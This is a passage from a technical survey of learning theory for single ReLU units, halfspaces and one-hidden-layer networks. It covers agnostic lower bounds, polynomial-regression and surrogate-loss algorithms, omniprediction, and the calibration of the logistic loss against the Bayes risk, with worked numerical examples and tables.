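A tiny amount of label noise defeats this trick. Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions have length close to 32, and fewer than one in 100 million is longer than 38. An adversary can set the label of every input longer than 38 to zero and hardly change OPT, which makes requests for those inputs useless. If the direction of w is random, the unit is active on any given input of length 38 or less with probability at most about 0.5%, so the learner typically needs hundreds of requests to see its first positive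 label. Until then, it cannot distinguish the unit from labels that are always zero. In higher dimensions, the adversary can start setting labels to zero closer to the typical length, and the maximum probability of finding the unit active approaches p.

By the theorem, a learner needs 1/p^(1−o(1)) + d requests, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an error of about p/log²(1/p), where o(1) tends to zero as d grows. Since OPT can be exponentially smaller than p, a constant-factor guarantee is no easier. The term d arises because, after r requests, the learner has information only about the part of w in the span of those r inputs, which for a random w has a fraction r/d of its squared length.

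The bound for pools holds even without noise. Independent Gaussian inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so finding one active input in the pool barely helps the learner guess which others are active. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that k given inputs from the pool are all active with probability at most about (p·log(1/p))^k, and then count the possible sets of k inputs among the learner's requests. Enlarging the pool helps slowly, because it adds inputs only slightly better aligned with what the learner already knows. To match a learner that can choose its inputs freely, the pool would have to be larger than any polynomial in d.

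The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that nearly matches the lower bound for free requests. For units of bounded norm, it reaches error O(OPT) + ε with about d + min(1/p, 1/ε) requests, up to logarithmic factors. The bound includes a minimum because always predicting zero is accurate enough when p is well below ε.

### Exponential bounds for uniform accuracy

Lower bounds exponential in d exist for larger ReLU networks, but they concern a stricter goal than agnostic learning. Berner and colleagues ask for a predictor that is within ε of the target network at every input in the unit cube, not just on average. They prove that this takes a number of examples proportional to (1/ε)^d, even if all labels are clean and the learner chooses each input after seeing the earlier labels. The bound also grows with the network's depth and the size of its weights. For d = 15, seven layers, weights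 bounded by 2 and ε = 1/1024, it is about 10¹⁶⁰ examples.

Learning can require many samples because a small network can represent a narrow spike that most samples miss. For d = 15, the function max(0, 1 − 10·(|x₁ − c₁| + … + |x₁₅ − c₁₅|)) equals 1 at the point c and 0 outside a cube of side 0.2 around it. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network needs only 31 units. The unit cube contains 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, disjoint cubes of this size, and the spike could be in any of them. A learner that has checked only a billion of them has probably seen only zeros.

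The spike has little effect on the average squared loss. It occupies less than one part in 30 billion of the cube, so always predicting zero has a risk below 10⁻¹⁰ on uniform inputs. Experiments also show a gap between average and largest error, though a milder one. In one example, Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 points of a rapidly oscillating function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19.

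### What "statistical obstructions" refers to

Ji and colleagues justify their choice of the Bayes risk partly by citing four papers from 2020 for the claim that agnostic learning suffers from "computational and statistical obstructions". None of the four proves that agnostic learning needs an unreasonable number of examples.

- **Gradient descent on one-hidden-layer networks.** Goel and colleagues prove statistical-query lower bounds for clean or conditional-mean labels. In the example with d = 1,000 and six relevant coordinates, the target is one of about 10¹⁵ networks. The logarithm of that number is 35, so a learner with unlimited time would need few examples.
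- **Training depth-2 networks.** The paper by Goel and colleagues on NP-hardness gives lower bounds on running time. Its results about sample size are upper bounds, of order k⁴/ε² for arbitrary labels and k²/ε, up to logarithms, when some network in the class fits every label.
- **Gradient methods on a single neuron.** Yehudai and Shamir show that gradient descent can fail when some ReLU fits every label. The failure occurs even when the algorithm follows the exact gradient of the expected loss, which amounts to having infinite data. They stress that learning one neuron is "*not* an inherently difficult problem", because other algorithms do it efficiently.
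- **Agnostic learning of a single neuron.** The main results of Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, are positive. For bounded inputs and labels, gradient descent needs about 1/ε² examples for strictly increasing activations and about 1/ε⁴ for ReLUs, with no explicit dependence on d. For ReLUs the guarantee is only O(√OPT) + ε. The authors do not know whether the square root comes from their analysis or from the non-convex loss, but in neither case is a shortage of data the cause.

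The word "statistical" therefore most likely refers to statistical queries, although Ji and colleagues do not say so.

Agnostic learning is easier than approaching the Bayes risk in terms of sample size. For a class with bounded weights, one sample size is enough for agnostic learning under every distribution on bounded inputs and labels, but no single sample size guarantees a risk close to the Bayes risk for all of these distributions.

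## Algorithms that reach weaker guarantees

For a single unit, the lower bounds rule out learners that reach OPT + ε in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Efficient algorithms exist when the requirements are relaxed. Some keep the additive guarantee but run slowly when ε is small, while others run quickly but guarantee only a multiple of OPT. A third option is to assume that the label noise averages to zero at each input.

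### Polynomial regression for halfspaces

Adam Kalai and colleagues introduced the standard method for Gaussian inputs in 2005. Optimising over halfspaces is hard, so their algorithm optimises over polynomials instead.

1. Choose a degree r high enough that every halfspace f has some polynomial p of degree r with E|f(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε.
2. Replace each input with the list of all products of up to r of its coordinates. A polynomial of degree r is a linear function of this list.
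3. Find the polynomial P with the lowest average of |P(x) − y| on the examples. This is a convex problem, and linear programming solves it.
4. Try thresholds t between −1 and 1, and keep the one for which "predict +1 when P(x) ≥ t" makes the fewest errors on the examples.

To see why this reaches OPT + ε, let f be the best halfspace. With labels of ±1, |f(x) − y| is 2 where f errs and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 2·OPT. The polynomial near f therefore has an average absolute error of at most 2·OPT + ε, and P does at least as well, apart from sampling error. Suppose t is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. If y = 1 and P(x) = 0.4, the classifier errs when t exceeds 0.4, which has probability 0.3, or half of |P(x) − y|. For any x and y the probability of error is at most half of |P(x) − y|, so a random threshold errs at a rate of at most OPT + ε/2 on average, and the best threshold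 does no worse. The absolute value in step 3 matters because, as Pesenti and colleagues note, earlier algorithms that minimise the squared error guarantee only a constant multiple of OPT.

The running time depends on the degree r. Pesenti and colleagues give a short proof that r of about 1/ε² is enough, up to a logarithmic factor. They first smooth the halfspace by replacing f(x) with the average of f(ρx + √(1−ρ²)·Y), where Y is a fresh Gaussian vector and ρ is slightly below 1. This turns the jump at the boundary into a ramp. Then they expand the smoothed function in Hermite polynomials and drop every term above degree r.

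Smoothing changes f by an average of twice the probability that x and its noisy copy fall on opposite sides of the boundary. If the boundary passes through the origin, that probability is arccos(ρ)/π. Smoothing also multiplies each term of degree j by ρ^j, so the dropped terms, those of degree above r, have a root-mean-square size of at most ρ^(r+1). With ρ = 0.997 and r = 1,000, smoothing and dropping terms each contribute about 0.05, for a total error of about 0.1. Halving the smoothing error requires 1 − ρ to be four times smaller, and r must then be about four times larger, which gives the 1/ε² factor in the degree. A construction designed for halfspaces avoids the logarithmic factor.

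The algorithm therefore takes time d^(O(1/ε²)), which is rarely practical. With d = 100, there are 176,851 products of up to three coordinates and about 47 trillion products of up to ten. The lower bounds have nearly the same exponent, so a much faster algorithm with the additive guarantee is unlikely.

### ReLUs and inputs that are not Gaussian

For a ReLU, step 3 becomes ordinary least squares and step 4 disappears. A ReLU has a kink instead of a jump, so polynomials approximate it better. On Gaussian inputs, the best polynomial of degree 10 is within 0.036 of max(0, z) in root mean square. If the best ReLU has a squared loss of 0.25, some polynomial of degree 10 has a squared loss of at most (0.5 + 0.036)², or about 0.287.

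This distance shrinks as r^(−3/4), so reducing it to ε takes a degree of about 1/ε^(4/3). Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that this exponent is optimal for correlational methods.

Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated only under the Gaussian distribution. Other input distributions usually have no explicit family of uncorrelated polynomials, especially when the coordinates depend on one another. Koehler and Wu (2025), in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*, avoid this problem by using Fourier analysis, which represents a function as a sum of waves.

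Let g be the best degree-r polynomial approximation to the target f. The residual f − g has zero correlation with every power of the input up to the r-th, so the weighted residual (f − g times the input density) has a Fourier transform close to zero at low frequencies. The approximation error is the inner product of this weighted residual with f, so it is small if f consists mostly of low frequencies. The high-frequency part of a ReLU decays slowly because of its kink, and reaching accuracy ε requires frequencies up to about 1/ε.

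The degree depends on how often the inputs take extreme values. If every projection of the input has tails as light as a Gaussian's, a degree of about 1/ε² is enough. If the tails are only exponential, the degree is exponential in 1/ε. In both cases, the learner achieves OPT + ε for ReLUs in time polynomial in d for fixed ε, for any labels with a finite fourth moment.

Koehler and Wu also study a weaker benchmark than OPT, the error of the best halfspace after Gaussian noise of size σ is added to each input. With this benchmark, for halfspaces and inputs with Gaussian-like tails, the exponent of d is a power of log(1/ε) and 1/σ instead of 1/ε². The known hard instances are no longer hard under this benchmark. In the square-wave construction, a halfspace beats guessing only because its output jumps inside a single band. If the bands are 0.1 wide and σ is 0.2, the noise spreads the jump over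 several bands and the advantage almost disappears.

### One ReLU on inputs of bounded length

When inputs and weights have length at most 1, *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (Goel, Kanade and colleagues, 2016) gives an improper learner that achieves the additive guarantee for every input distribution without putting 1/ε in the exponent of d. The learner also starts with polynomials, but it needs only one variable because the score w·x always lies between −1 and 1. On that interval, a polynomial of degree about 1/ε is within ε of max(0, z) at every point. Degree 10 gives an error of 0.014.

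The learner searches among functions of the form a₁K(x₁, x) + … + a_N·K(x_N, x), where x₁, …, x_N are the training inputs and K(x, x′) = 1 + (x·x′) + … + (x·x′)^r. Every such function is a polynomial of degree at most r, but the learner never lists the products of coordinates. With d = 100 and r = 10, that list would have 47 trillion entries, while computing K takes little more than 100 multiplications. Finding a₁, …, a_N is a convex problem with one unknown per example.

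The number of examples depends on the size of the polynomial's coefficients. Since w has length at most 1, the coefficient vector of (w·x)^i also has length at most 1, whatever d is. The total size therefore depends only on the one-variable polynomial, whose coefficients grow exponentially with its degree. This gives the running time of 2^(O(1/ε))·poly(d). The same approach fails for halfspaces, because no continuous function stays close to a step function around its jump.

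### Constant-factor guarantees for one ReLU

The first constant-factor learners were for halfspaces. Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long achieved error O(OPT) + ε for halfspaces through the origin when the input distribution is log-concave, by repeatedly retraining on examples close to the current boundary. Later work extended this to halfspaces with any threshold on Gaussian inputs.

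In 2019 Goel and colleagues used these algorithms to learn a ReLU on Gaussian inputs. Their reduction turns the real-valued labels into binary ones and runs a halfspace learner. The resulting squared loss is O(OPT^(2/3)) + ε, and a rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose we mark an example positive when its label exceeds τ. A halfspace with the right weights disagrees with these marks mostly in two cases:

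- The ReLU's output is positive but below about 2τ, which happens on a fraction of inputs proportional to τ.
- The label is more than τ away from the ReLU's output, which happens on at most a fraction OPT/τ² of inputs.

The sum is smallest when τ is about OPT^(1/3). The halfspace learner then finds the direction to within an angle of order OPT^(1/3). The squared loss grows with the square of the angle, so the guarantee is of order OPT^(2/3). When OPT = 0.001, this is of order 0.01, ten times OPT.

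*Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues, 2020) brought this down to O(OPT) + ε for all log-concave inputs, using a surrogate loss. For an activation σ, the surrogate is the integral of σ(a) − y from a = 0 to a = w·x. Its derivative in w·x is σ(w·x) − y, which never decreases as w·x grows, so the surrogate is convex and gradient descent finds its minimum. The gradient with respect to w is the average of (σ(w·x) − y)·x. The gradient of the squared loss has an extra factor σ′(w·x), which is zero wherever a ReLU is inactive.

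For Gaussian inputs and a ReLU without a threshold, a short calculation shows why arbitrary noise does not mislead the surrogate's gradient by much. Let v be the weights of the best ReLU and w the current weights. The component of the gradient along w − v, multiplied by the length of w − v, is

E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))·(w − v)·x] + E[(σ(v·x) − y)·(w − v)·x].

The first term is the signal. Since max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2, it splits into two parts. The part from |z| changes sign when x becomes −x, so it averages to zero, and the rest equals ½‖w − v‖². The second term is the effect of the noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its absolute value is at most √OPT·‖w − v‖ for any labels.

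The signal is therefore stronger whenever w is more than 2√OPT away from v, and a small step of gradient descent then moves w closer to v. The gradient is zero at the minimum of the surrogate, so ‖w − v‖ is at most 2√OPT there. The outputs of the two ReLUs then differ by at most 2·OPT in mean square. By the triangle inequality, the learner's root-mean-square error is at most √OPT + √(2·OPT), so its squared loss is at most (1 + √2)²·OPT, or about 5.8·OPT.

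When the weights are within 2√OPT of v, the noise can outweigh the signal, so minimising the surrogate alone may not bring the error below some fixed constant times OPT. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore add a second stage that reaches error (1 + η)·OPT + ε for any constant η > 0, if the inputs have Gaussian-like tails. It uses the approximate weights w to split the inputs into three regions, predicting 0 where w·x is very negative, fitting a linear function where it is very positive, and fitting a polynomial of degree about 1/η³ in the slab between. Setting η close to ε recovers the additive guarantee, but the running time becomes d^(poly(1/ε)), as the lower bounds require.

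### Gradient descent on the squared loss itself

The surrogate is a theoretical tool. Practitioners usually minimise the squared loss directly, an approach Frei and colleagues studied in 2020. If the activation is strictly increasing, its slope stays between two positive constants γ and L on bounded inputs, so the extra factor σ′(w·x) in the gradient only rescales each example's contribution. They prove a risk bound of (12L³/γ³ + 2)·OPT plus a term that vanishes with more data. For a sigmoid with inputs and weights of length at most 1, the constant is about 164, so the guarantee is informative only when OPT is tiny.

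With a ReLU, the factor is zero on about half the inputs, and the guarantee weakens to O(√OPT) + ε. The guarantee is weaker because of how the proof bounds the noise term. In the calculation for the surrogate, this term shrinks as w approaches v, but Frei and colleagues bound ‖w − v‖ by 1 throughout training, so their noise term stays at √OPT.

Diakonikolas, Kontonis, Tzamos and Zarifis (2022) removed the square root for log-concave and similar inputs by showing that gradient descent on the squared loss gets within a constant factor of the optimal loss. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, then weakened the assumptions about the inputs. They run stochastic gradient descent on the surrogate, using a fresh batch of examples at each step. They mainly assume that the data vary in every direction among the inputs on which the best ReLU is clearly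 active, and they also need the tails to fall at least as fast as r^(−5).

These conditions allow heavy-tailed and discrete inputs, such as uniformly random bit strings. The algorithm needs about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, when the tails are exponential, and more when they are heavier. By contrast, in 2021 Diakonikolas and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns halfspaces to within a constant factor on any discrete distribution. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) has since made progress on bit strings.

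### Units that are rarely active

All these constant-factor results for ReLUs require the unit to be active on a substantial share of the inputs. If the unit has a large threshold t, a tiny amount of noise can reverse the gradient. Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*, give a one-dimensional example. With t = 4.75, the unit is active on one input in a million. Let the labels follow the unit when x is positive and equal a small constant, 0.00002, when x is negative.

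| Part of the labels | Mean square | Average of x times this part |
|---|---|---|
| Unit, max(0, x − 4.75) | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | +1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Noise, 0.00002 when x < 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The unit contributes over 300 times as much to the squared loss as the noise does, so always predicting zero is a poor answer. But the average of x·y, which determines the first gradient step from zero weights, points the wrong way. Small but widespread noise affects this average much more than it affects the squared loss, because the average is linear in the labels and the loss is quadratic.

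Guo and Vijayaraghavan prove that no efficient correlational SQ algorithm, and therefore no standard gradient descent with noisy averages, achieves a constant-factor approximation for all thresholds. Their own algorithm achieves one by using the labels to filter the examples, keeping only those whose label has absolute value at least 1/t. Noise with a small squared loss cannot produce many labels that large, so most of the remaining examples lie where the unit is active, far out in the direction v. The direction in which these inputs are most spread out is therefore close to v. Reweighted gradient descent then refines this estimate until the loss is O(OPT) + ε.

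The 2026 query learner by Diakonikolas and colleagues shows that the main difficulty is the first stage, finding a good starting direction. If the starting angle to v is at most about 2/t radians, or 24 degrees for t = 4.75, the signal in the gradient exceeds the noise until the loss is O(OPT + ε), so gradient descent on unit vectors can reach that loss. The signal is tiny when the unit is rarely active, so the learner chooses its own inputs to estimate the signal with few labels.

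### Noise that averages to zero

Under the conditional-mean model, the average label at each input x is σ(v·x), so σ(v·x) − y averages to zero and the noise term in the surrogate calculation is zero. The signal term is at least the mean squared difference between σ(w·x) and σ(v·x), for any input distribution and any nondecreasing activation with slope at most 1. Each step therefore makes progress until the predictions are close to the conditional mean, and the learner reaches OPT + ε.

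Sham Kakade and colleagues proved this in 2011 for GLMtron, an algorithm that runs gradient descent on the surrogate. It works for every distribution on inputs of bounded length, including the adversarial ones that make the agnostic problem hard. Frei and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the squared loss also reaches OPT + ε in this model, although for ReLUs they require the inputs to be spread out near the origin. They need about 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

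The activation must be monotone. With a cosine activation, which is hard to learn even with very small noise, the signal term can be negative.

### One predictor for many losses

GLMtron requires a known activation. A single-index model is a function ρ(w·x) in which both the weights w and the nondecreasing function ρ are unknown. Isotron learns such models when the conditional mean of the labels has this form. When the labels are arbitrary, the learner doesn't know which surrogate loss to minimise, because each ρ has its own, called its matching loss, such as the logistic loss for the sigmoid.

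Omniprediction solves this by handling all the matching losses at once. An omnipredictor is a predictor p trained before anyone has chosen the loss. For each loss, a fixed transformation of p's output does nearly as well as the best linear score. Two properties of p are sufficient:

- The error y − p(x) is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x.
- The predictions are calibrated, so that among inputs with prediction 0.7 the labels average 0.7.

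*Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) converts this into a guarantee about squared loss. If the slope of ρ always lies between α and β, each matching loss is proportional to the squared error up to a factor of β/α, so the predictor's squared loss is at most (β/α)·OPT + ε. For a leaky ReLU with slopes 0.1 and 1, the bound is 10·OPT + ε.

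A function with flat parts, such as a ReLU, has minimum slope α = 0. Adding a small slope α changes its output by about αB, where B bounds the length of the weight vector. The guarantee becomes roughly (√OPT + αB)²/α, and the best choice of α gives about 4B√OPT. Gollakota and colleagues prove a bound of this form, O(B√OPT) + ε, assuming only that the inputs have bounded second moments.

This generality weakens the guarantee. With B = 1 and OPT = 0.01, the estimate 4B√OPT is 0.4, while always predicting ½ has error at most 0.25 for labels between 0 and 1. Gollakota and colleagues also adapt the hardness result for constant factors to show that some dependence on B is unavoidable.

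The omnipredictors above need not be single-index models. In 2025, Lunjia Hu, Kevin Tian and Chutong Yang built an efficient omnipredictor from about 1/ε² single-index models and asked whether a single one would suffice. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues proved in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) that it does, even when the labels are arbitrary. For smooth losses, about 1/ε² examples are enough in any dimension. However, their learner searches a finite set of candidates, and they do not claim that it runs in polynomial time.

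### Status by input assumption

The next table applies to a single unit or halfspace. "Efficient" means time polynomial in d and 1/ε, except in the first column of guarantees, where ε is a fixed constant. "Hard" means that an efficient learner would contradict an assumption about noisy equations or lattices. "Open" means that the works discussed here give neither an algorithm nor a lower bound. In the last column, the conditional-mean model allows no noise for halfspaces, because labels of ±1 can average to ±1 only if they never vary.

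| Target and inputs | OPT + ε, fixed ε | OPT + ε, any ε | C·OPT + ε | OPT + ε, conditional-mean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace, Gaussian inputs | efficient | hard | efficient | efficient |
| Halfspace, arbitrary inputs | hard | hard | hard | efficient |
| ReLU without threshold, log-concave inputs | efficient | hard | efficient | efficient |
| ReLU with any threshold, Gaussian inputs | efficient | hard | efficient | efficient |
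| ReLU with any threshold, log-concave inputs | efficient | hard | open | efficient |
| ReLU, inputs and weights of length at most 1 | efficient | hard | hard | efficient |
| ReLU, arbitrary bounded inputs, weights polynomial in d | hard | hard | hard | efficient |

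## Competing with the Bayes risk by early-stopped gradient descent

The learners discussed so far compete with a fixed class, often a single unit, even when their own predictors are larger. Ji and colleagues instead train a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on the logistic loss and compare it with the Bayes risk. They assume that the inputs have Euclidean norm at most 1, but the labels may depend on the inputs in any way.

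They give two reasons for the change. One is that a ReLU network with enough hidden units can approximate any measurable function as closely as we like. The lowest risk over networks of every width therefore equals the Bayes risk, and an analysis that lets the width grow has no natural smaller class as a benchmark. The other is that gradient descent minimises the logistic loss, while the goal is usually a low misclassification rate. A logistic risk close to the Bayes risk guarantees a misclassification rate close to the lowest possible, but if the logistic risk is only close to the best in a smaller class, the misclassification rate can be very poor.

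### What a small excess logistic risk guarantees

Fix an input and let p be the probability that its label is +1. A score r corresponds to the predicted probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−r)). The logistic loss is −ln q if the label is +1 and −ln(1 − q) if it is −1, so the expected loss is −p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q). This is smallest when q = p, and any other q costs an extra

p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

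This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at least 2(p − q)². Averaging over the inputs shows that the excess logistic risk is at least 2·E[(p − q)²], twice the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Ji and colleagues call this the calibration error.

The misclassification rate suffers only where q is on the wrong side of ½. The classifier then predicts the less likely label, which adds |2p − 1| to its error at that input. Since ½ lies between p and q, this addition is at most 2|p − q|. An average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square, so the excess misclassification risk is at most 2√E[(p − q)²]. Together, the two steps give

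½·(excess misclassification)² ≤ 2·E[(p − q)²] ≤ excess logistic risk.

If the excess logistic risk is 0.02, the predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.1 in root mean square, and the excess misclassification risk is at most 0.2. The bound on misclassification risk is nearly tight. If p = 0.6 at every input and the network's score is always just below zero, the excess logistic risk is about 0.0201, and the classifier errs 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the Bayes classifier.

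The guarantee improves when the labels are less noisy. If p is always at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, every wrong prediction adds at least 0.37 to the expected logistic loss, so an excess logistic risk of 0.02 allows an excess misclassification risk of at most 0.044. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in *Large margin classifiers*, prove general versions of the guarantee and of this improvement. For each surrogate loss, they compute the best possible bound on the excess misclassification risk in terms of the excess surrogate risk. They also show that a convex loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that it has a nontrivial bound of this kind, exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses all satisfy this condition.

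The derivation relies on choosing the score at each input separately. In a restricted class, a better score at one input can force a worse score at another.

### Where linear scores fail

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives a distribution on four points of a line that shows how badly this can fail. Here is a version with numbers.

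| Input x | Label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 5% |
| −0.1 | −1 | 45% |
| 0.1 | +1 | 45% |
| 1 | −1 | 5% |

The best halfspace predicts +1 when x is positive and errs on 10% of the examples. Now minimise the logistic loss over linear scores w·x + b. The distribution is symmetric, so the best b is zero, and the logistic risk is

0.9·ln(1 + e^(−w/10)) + 0.1·ln(1 + e^w).

The slope of the risk at w = 0 is −0.045 + 0.05 = 0.005, so the risk falls as w becomes negative, and its minimum is at about w = −0.18. The classifier with this w predicts +1 when x is negative and errs on 90% of the examples. The two outer points are rare, but they lie ten times as far out as the others, and the loss on a misclassified point grows with its distance from the boundary.

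This does not contradict the calibration inequality. The label depends only on x, so the Bayes risk is zero for both losses. The best linear score has a logistic risk of 0.693, almost the same as the risk of always outputting zero. The inequality allows any misclassification rate when the excess risk is that large. A piecewise linear score with bends at −0.1 and 0.1 has the correct sign at all four points, so a small ReLU network can bring both risks to zero.

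A margin assumption helps only if the best linear predictor makes very few errors. Suppose some weight vector of length at most B gives all but a fraction ν of the examples a score z of at least 1 on the correct side. Ben-David and colleagues show that minimising the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), gives an error rate of at most (B + 1)·ν. No convex loss can improve this bound by more than a factor of about two. With B = 10 and ν = 0.1%, the bound is 1.1%. In the four-point example, B = 10 and ν = 10%, so the bound is 110%.

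Anyone who looked at the error rate in that example could repair the classifier by reversing its sign. Reversing the sign does not help in a construction by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, where labels are wrong only through random flips. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates their theorem from 2010. For every noise rate below one half and every loss in a broad convex family that includes the logistic loss, there are three points in the plane that some halfspace classifies perfectly before the flips, but the linear score that minimises the loss on the noisy data is wrong on half of the clean data.

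The table gives an instance for the logistic loss with 10% of the labels flipped. All clean labels are +1, and the scores are w·x with no constant term.

| Input | Share | Bayes-optimal score | Score of the logistic minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| (0.02, −0.02) | 50% | 2.20 | −0.14 |
| (0.02, 0.10) | 25% | 2.20 | 0.98 |

Without noise, the weight on the first coordinate could grow until all three scores were large. With noise, a high score at (1, 0) incurs a large loss whenever that point's label flips, so this weight stays near 2.5. The second weight must then raise the third point's score, which lowers the second point's score.

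In this example the Bayes classifier is a halfspace, so OPT and the Bayes risk for misclassification are both 10%. Minimizing the logistic loss still fails because the class contains no score function that is nearly optimal for that loss.

Many later papers blamed the failure on convex losses or on boosting, the method that Long and Servedio had studied. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, trace it to the linear class. Their boosting algorithm works with several kinds of model. With the same loss and boosting scheme, it fails on the Long–Servedio data when it uses linear scores, but finds the Bayes-optimal predictor at any noise level when it uses decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers. Their analysis assumes that the training data cover the whole domain, so it does not address generalisation to new inputs.

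*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) describes bounds that do apply to restricted classes. They include an extra term, the minimisability gap, which is the difference between the lowest risk in the class and the average loss from picking the best member of the class separately for each input. The gap is zero for the class of all measurable functions and in realizable cases. For linear scores on the four-point distribution, the logistic gap is 0.69, which is so large that the bound rules out no error rate.

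### Convex surrogates on Gaussian inputs

These examples depend on where the points lie. Gaussian inputs reduce the excess error but do not eliminate it. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) constructs a single noisy distribution on Gaussian inputs for which minimising any convex surrogate loss gives a halfspace with error at least of order OPT·√log(1/OPT).

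The noise flips the labels of points far from the origin. A convex loss on a mislabeled point grows at least in proportion to the point's distance from the boundary, so a few distant points can tilt the boundary noticeably. For OPT = 0.1% the factor √ln(1/OPT) is only 2.6. With heavier tails the factor is larger, because the flipped points can be further out. To reduce the effect of distant points, the same paper replaces the convex loss with a sigmoid that levels off at 1. Stochastic gradient descent on this non-convex loss reaches error O(OPT) + ε. Huang and Juba (2026) still cite the lower bound as the limit for convex surrogates on Gaussian inputs.

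In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) found that the error of logistic regression depends on how smooth the input density is. They built a bounded distribution in the plane, with a density that jumps at the edges of a few regions, on which the logistic minimiser has error at least √OPT/(60π). This bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 1 in 36,000. If the density changes smoothly with the angle, as the Gaussian density does, the minimiser's error is at most of order OPT·log(1/OPT). A further convex step, which minimises the hinge loss near the logistic solution, achieves the same order without the smoothness condition.

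### The network and the reference model

The network in the early-stopping theorem is

f(x) = (ρ/√m)·(a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_m·max(0, w_m·x)).

The signs a_j are random and fixed. Gradient descent trains only the weight vectors w_j, which start as standard Gaussian vectors. The temperature ρ scales the output. At an input of length 1, the untrained network's output has standard deviation ρ/√2. Where the true probability is close to ½, the correct score is close to zero, and a small ρ keeps the random initial output from obscuring it.

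Training runs t steps of gradient descent on the empirical logistic risk, with step size 4/ρ². The learner then keeps the weights with the lowest empirical risk among all iterates within a chosen distance, the stopping radius, of the initialization. The radius may be infinite, and then only the number of steps limits training.

Ji and colleagues use an infinite-width network, the reference model, to measure how difficult a distribution is. The model assigns a vector U(v) to every Gaussian weight vector v. Its score at x is the average of U(v)·x over all v, counting the term as zero when v·x is negative. If U(v) is the same vector u for every v, the score is u·x/2, because half of all v have v·x ≥ 0. More varied choices of U give nonlinear functions. The complexity R is the larger of 4 and the maximum length of U(v).

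A score in this model never exceeds R/2 in absolute value, since at most half the terms count and each is at most R. With R = 4, the highest predicted probability is therefore 88%. Predicting 99% requires a score of 4.6, and so an R of at least 9.2. Functions that change quickly with the input generally need larger values of R. The reference model does not depend on the training sample or the network's random starting weights, so it cannot achieve a low risk by memorising examples.

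### The bound and its error terms

Let L be the logistic risk of a reference model, and let D be its excess over the Bayes risk, which is the average KL divergence derived above. With high probability, the excess logistic risk of the trained network is at most the sum of three terms.

- **Reference model error:** D + (e^(τ₁+τ₀) − 1)·L. The second part is the cost of imitating the infinite model with a finite network.
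- **Optimisation error:** e^(τ₁)·R²/(8t), which shrinks with more steps.
- **Generalisation error:** e^(τ₁)·(ρB + R)·τ_N, where B limits how far the selected weights can be from the start.

The three small quantities, up to constants and logarithms, are

τ₀ = ρ + √d/m^(1/4), τ₁ = ρ·B^(4/3)·√d/m^(1/6), τ_N = d^(3/2)/√N.

The bound holds for any reference model. A more complex model brings D closer to zero but increases R, which raises the other terms. Ji and colleagues show that for every ε > 0, some reference model has D ≤ ε and a finite R, provided that each input includes an extra constant coordinate. Without that coordinate, doubling x would double the score. The proof uses the classical result that a measurable function agrees with a continuous one on all but a small share of inputs, and then approximates the continuous function with an infinite-width network. It gives no upper bound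 on how large R must be.

The factors e^(τ₀) and e^(τ₁) come from a property of the logistic loss. If two networks' scores differ by at most τ at every input, their logistic risks differ by at most a factor of e^τ. When L is 0.01, scores that are off by 0.1 raise the risk by at most about 0.001. An additive argument would only bound the increase by 0.1.

### Width and sample size

Ji and colleagues work out three cases in which the excess logistic risk is of order ε. The widths below omit constants, logarithms, powers of d and, in the second and third rows, powers of R.

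| Distribution | Stopping radius | Temperature ρ | Width m | Width at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: a reference model has logistic risk at most ε | not needed | 1 | R⁸ | about 170,000 for R = 4.5 |
| Any | R/ρ, so the learner must know R | m^(−1/8) | 1/ε⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Any | infinite | m^(−1/8) | 1/ε^(40/3) | 2 × 10¹³ |

In the easy case, the labels are almost free of noise. A logistic risk of 0.1 requires scores of about 2.25, so R must be at least 4.5. If some reference model scores every example clearly on the correct side, scaling it up by about ln(1/ε) is enough, and the width grows only as a power of ln(1/ε). Earlier analyses reached similar widths by assuming separated data.

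With noisy labels the reference risk L stays large, so τ₀ and τ₁ must both be about ε. In the second row both are of order m^(−1/8), which gives a width of order 1/ε⁸. Without a known radius, the weights may move about √t/ρ, and the width must grow further to keep the network close to its linear approximation. These widths are far too large to be practical, but they come from the proof technique, and Ji and colleagues do not claim that a smaller network would fail.

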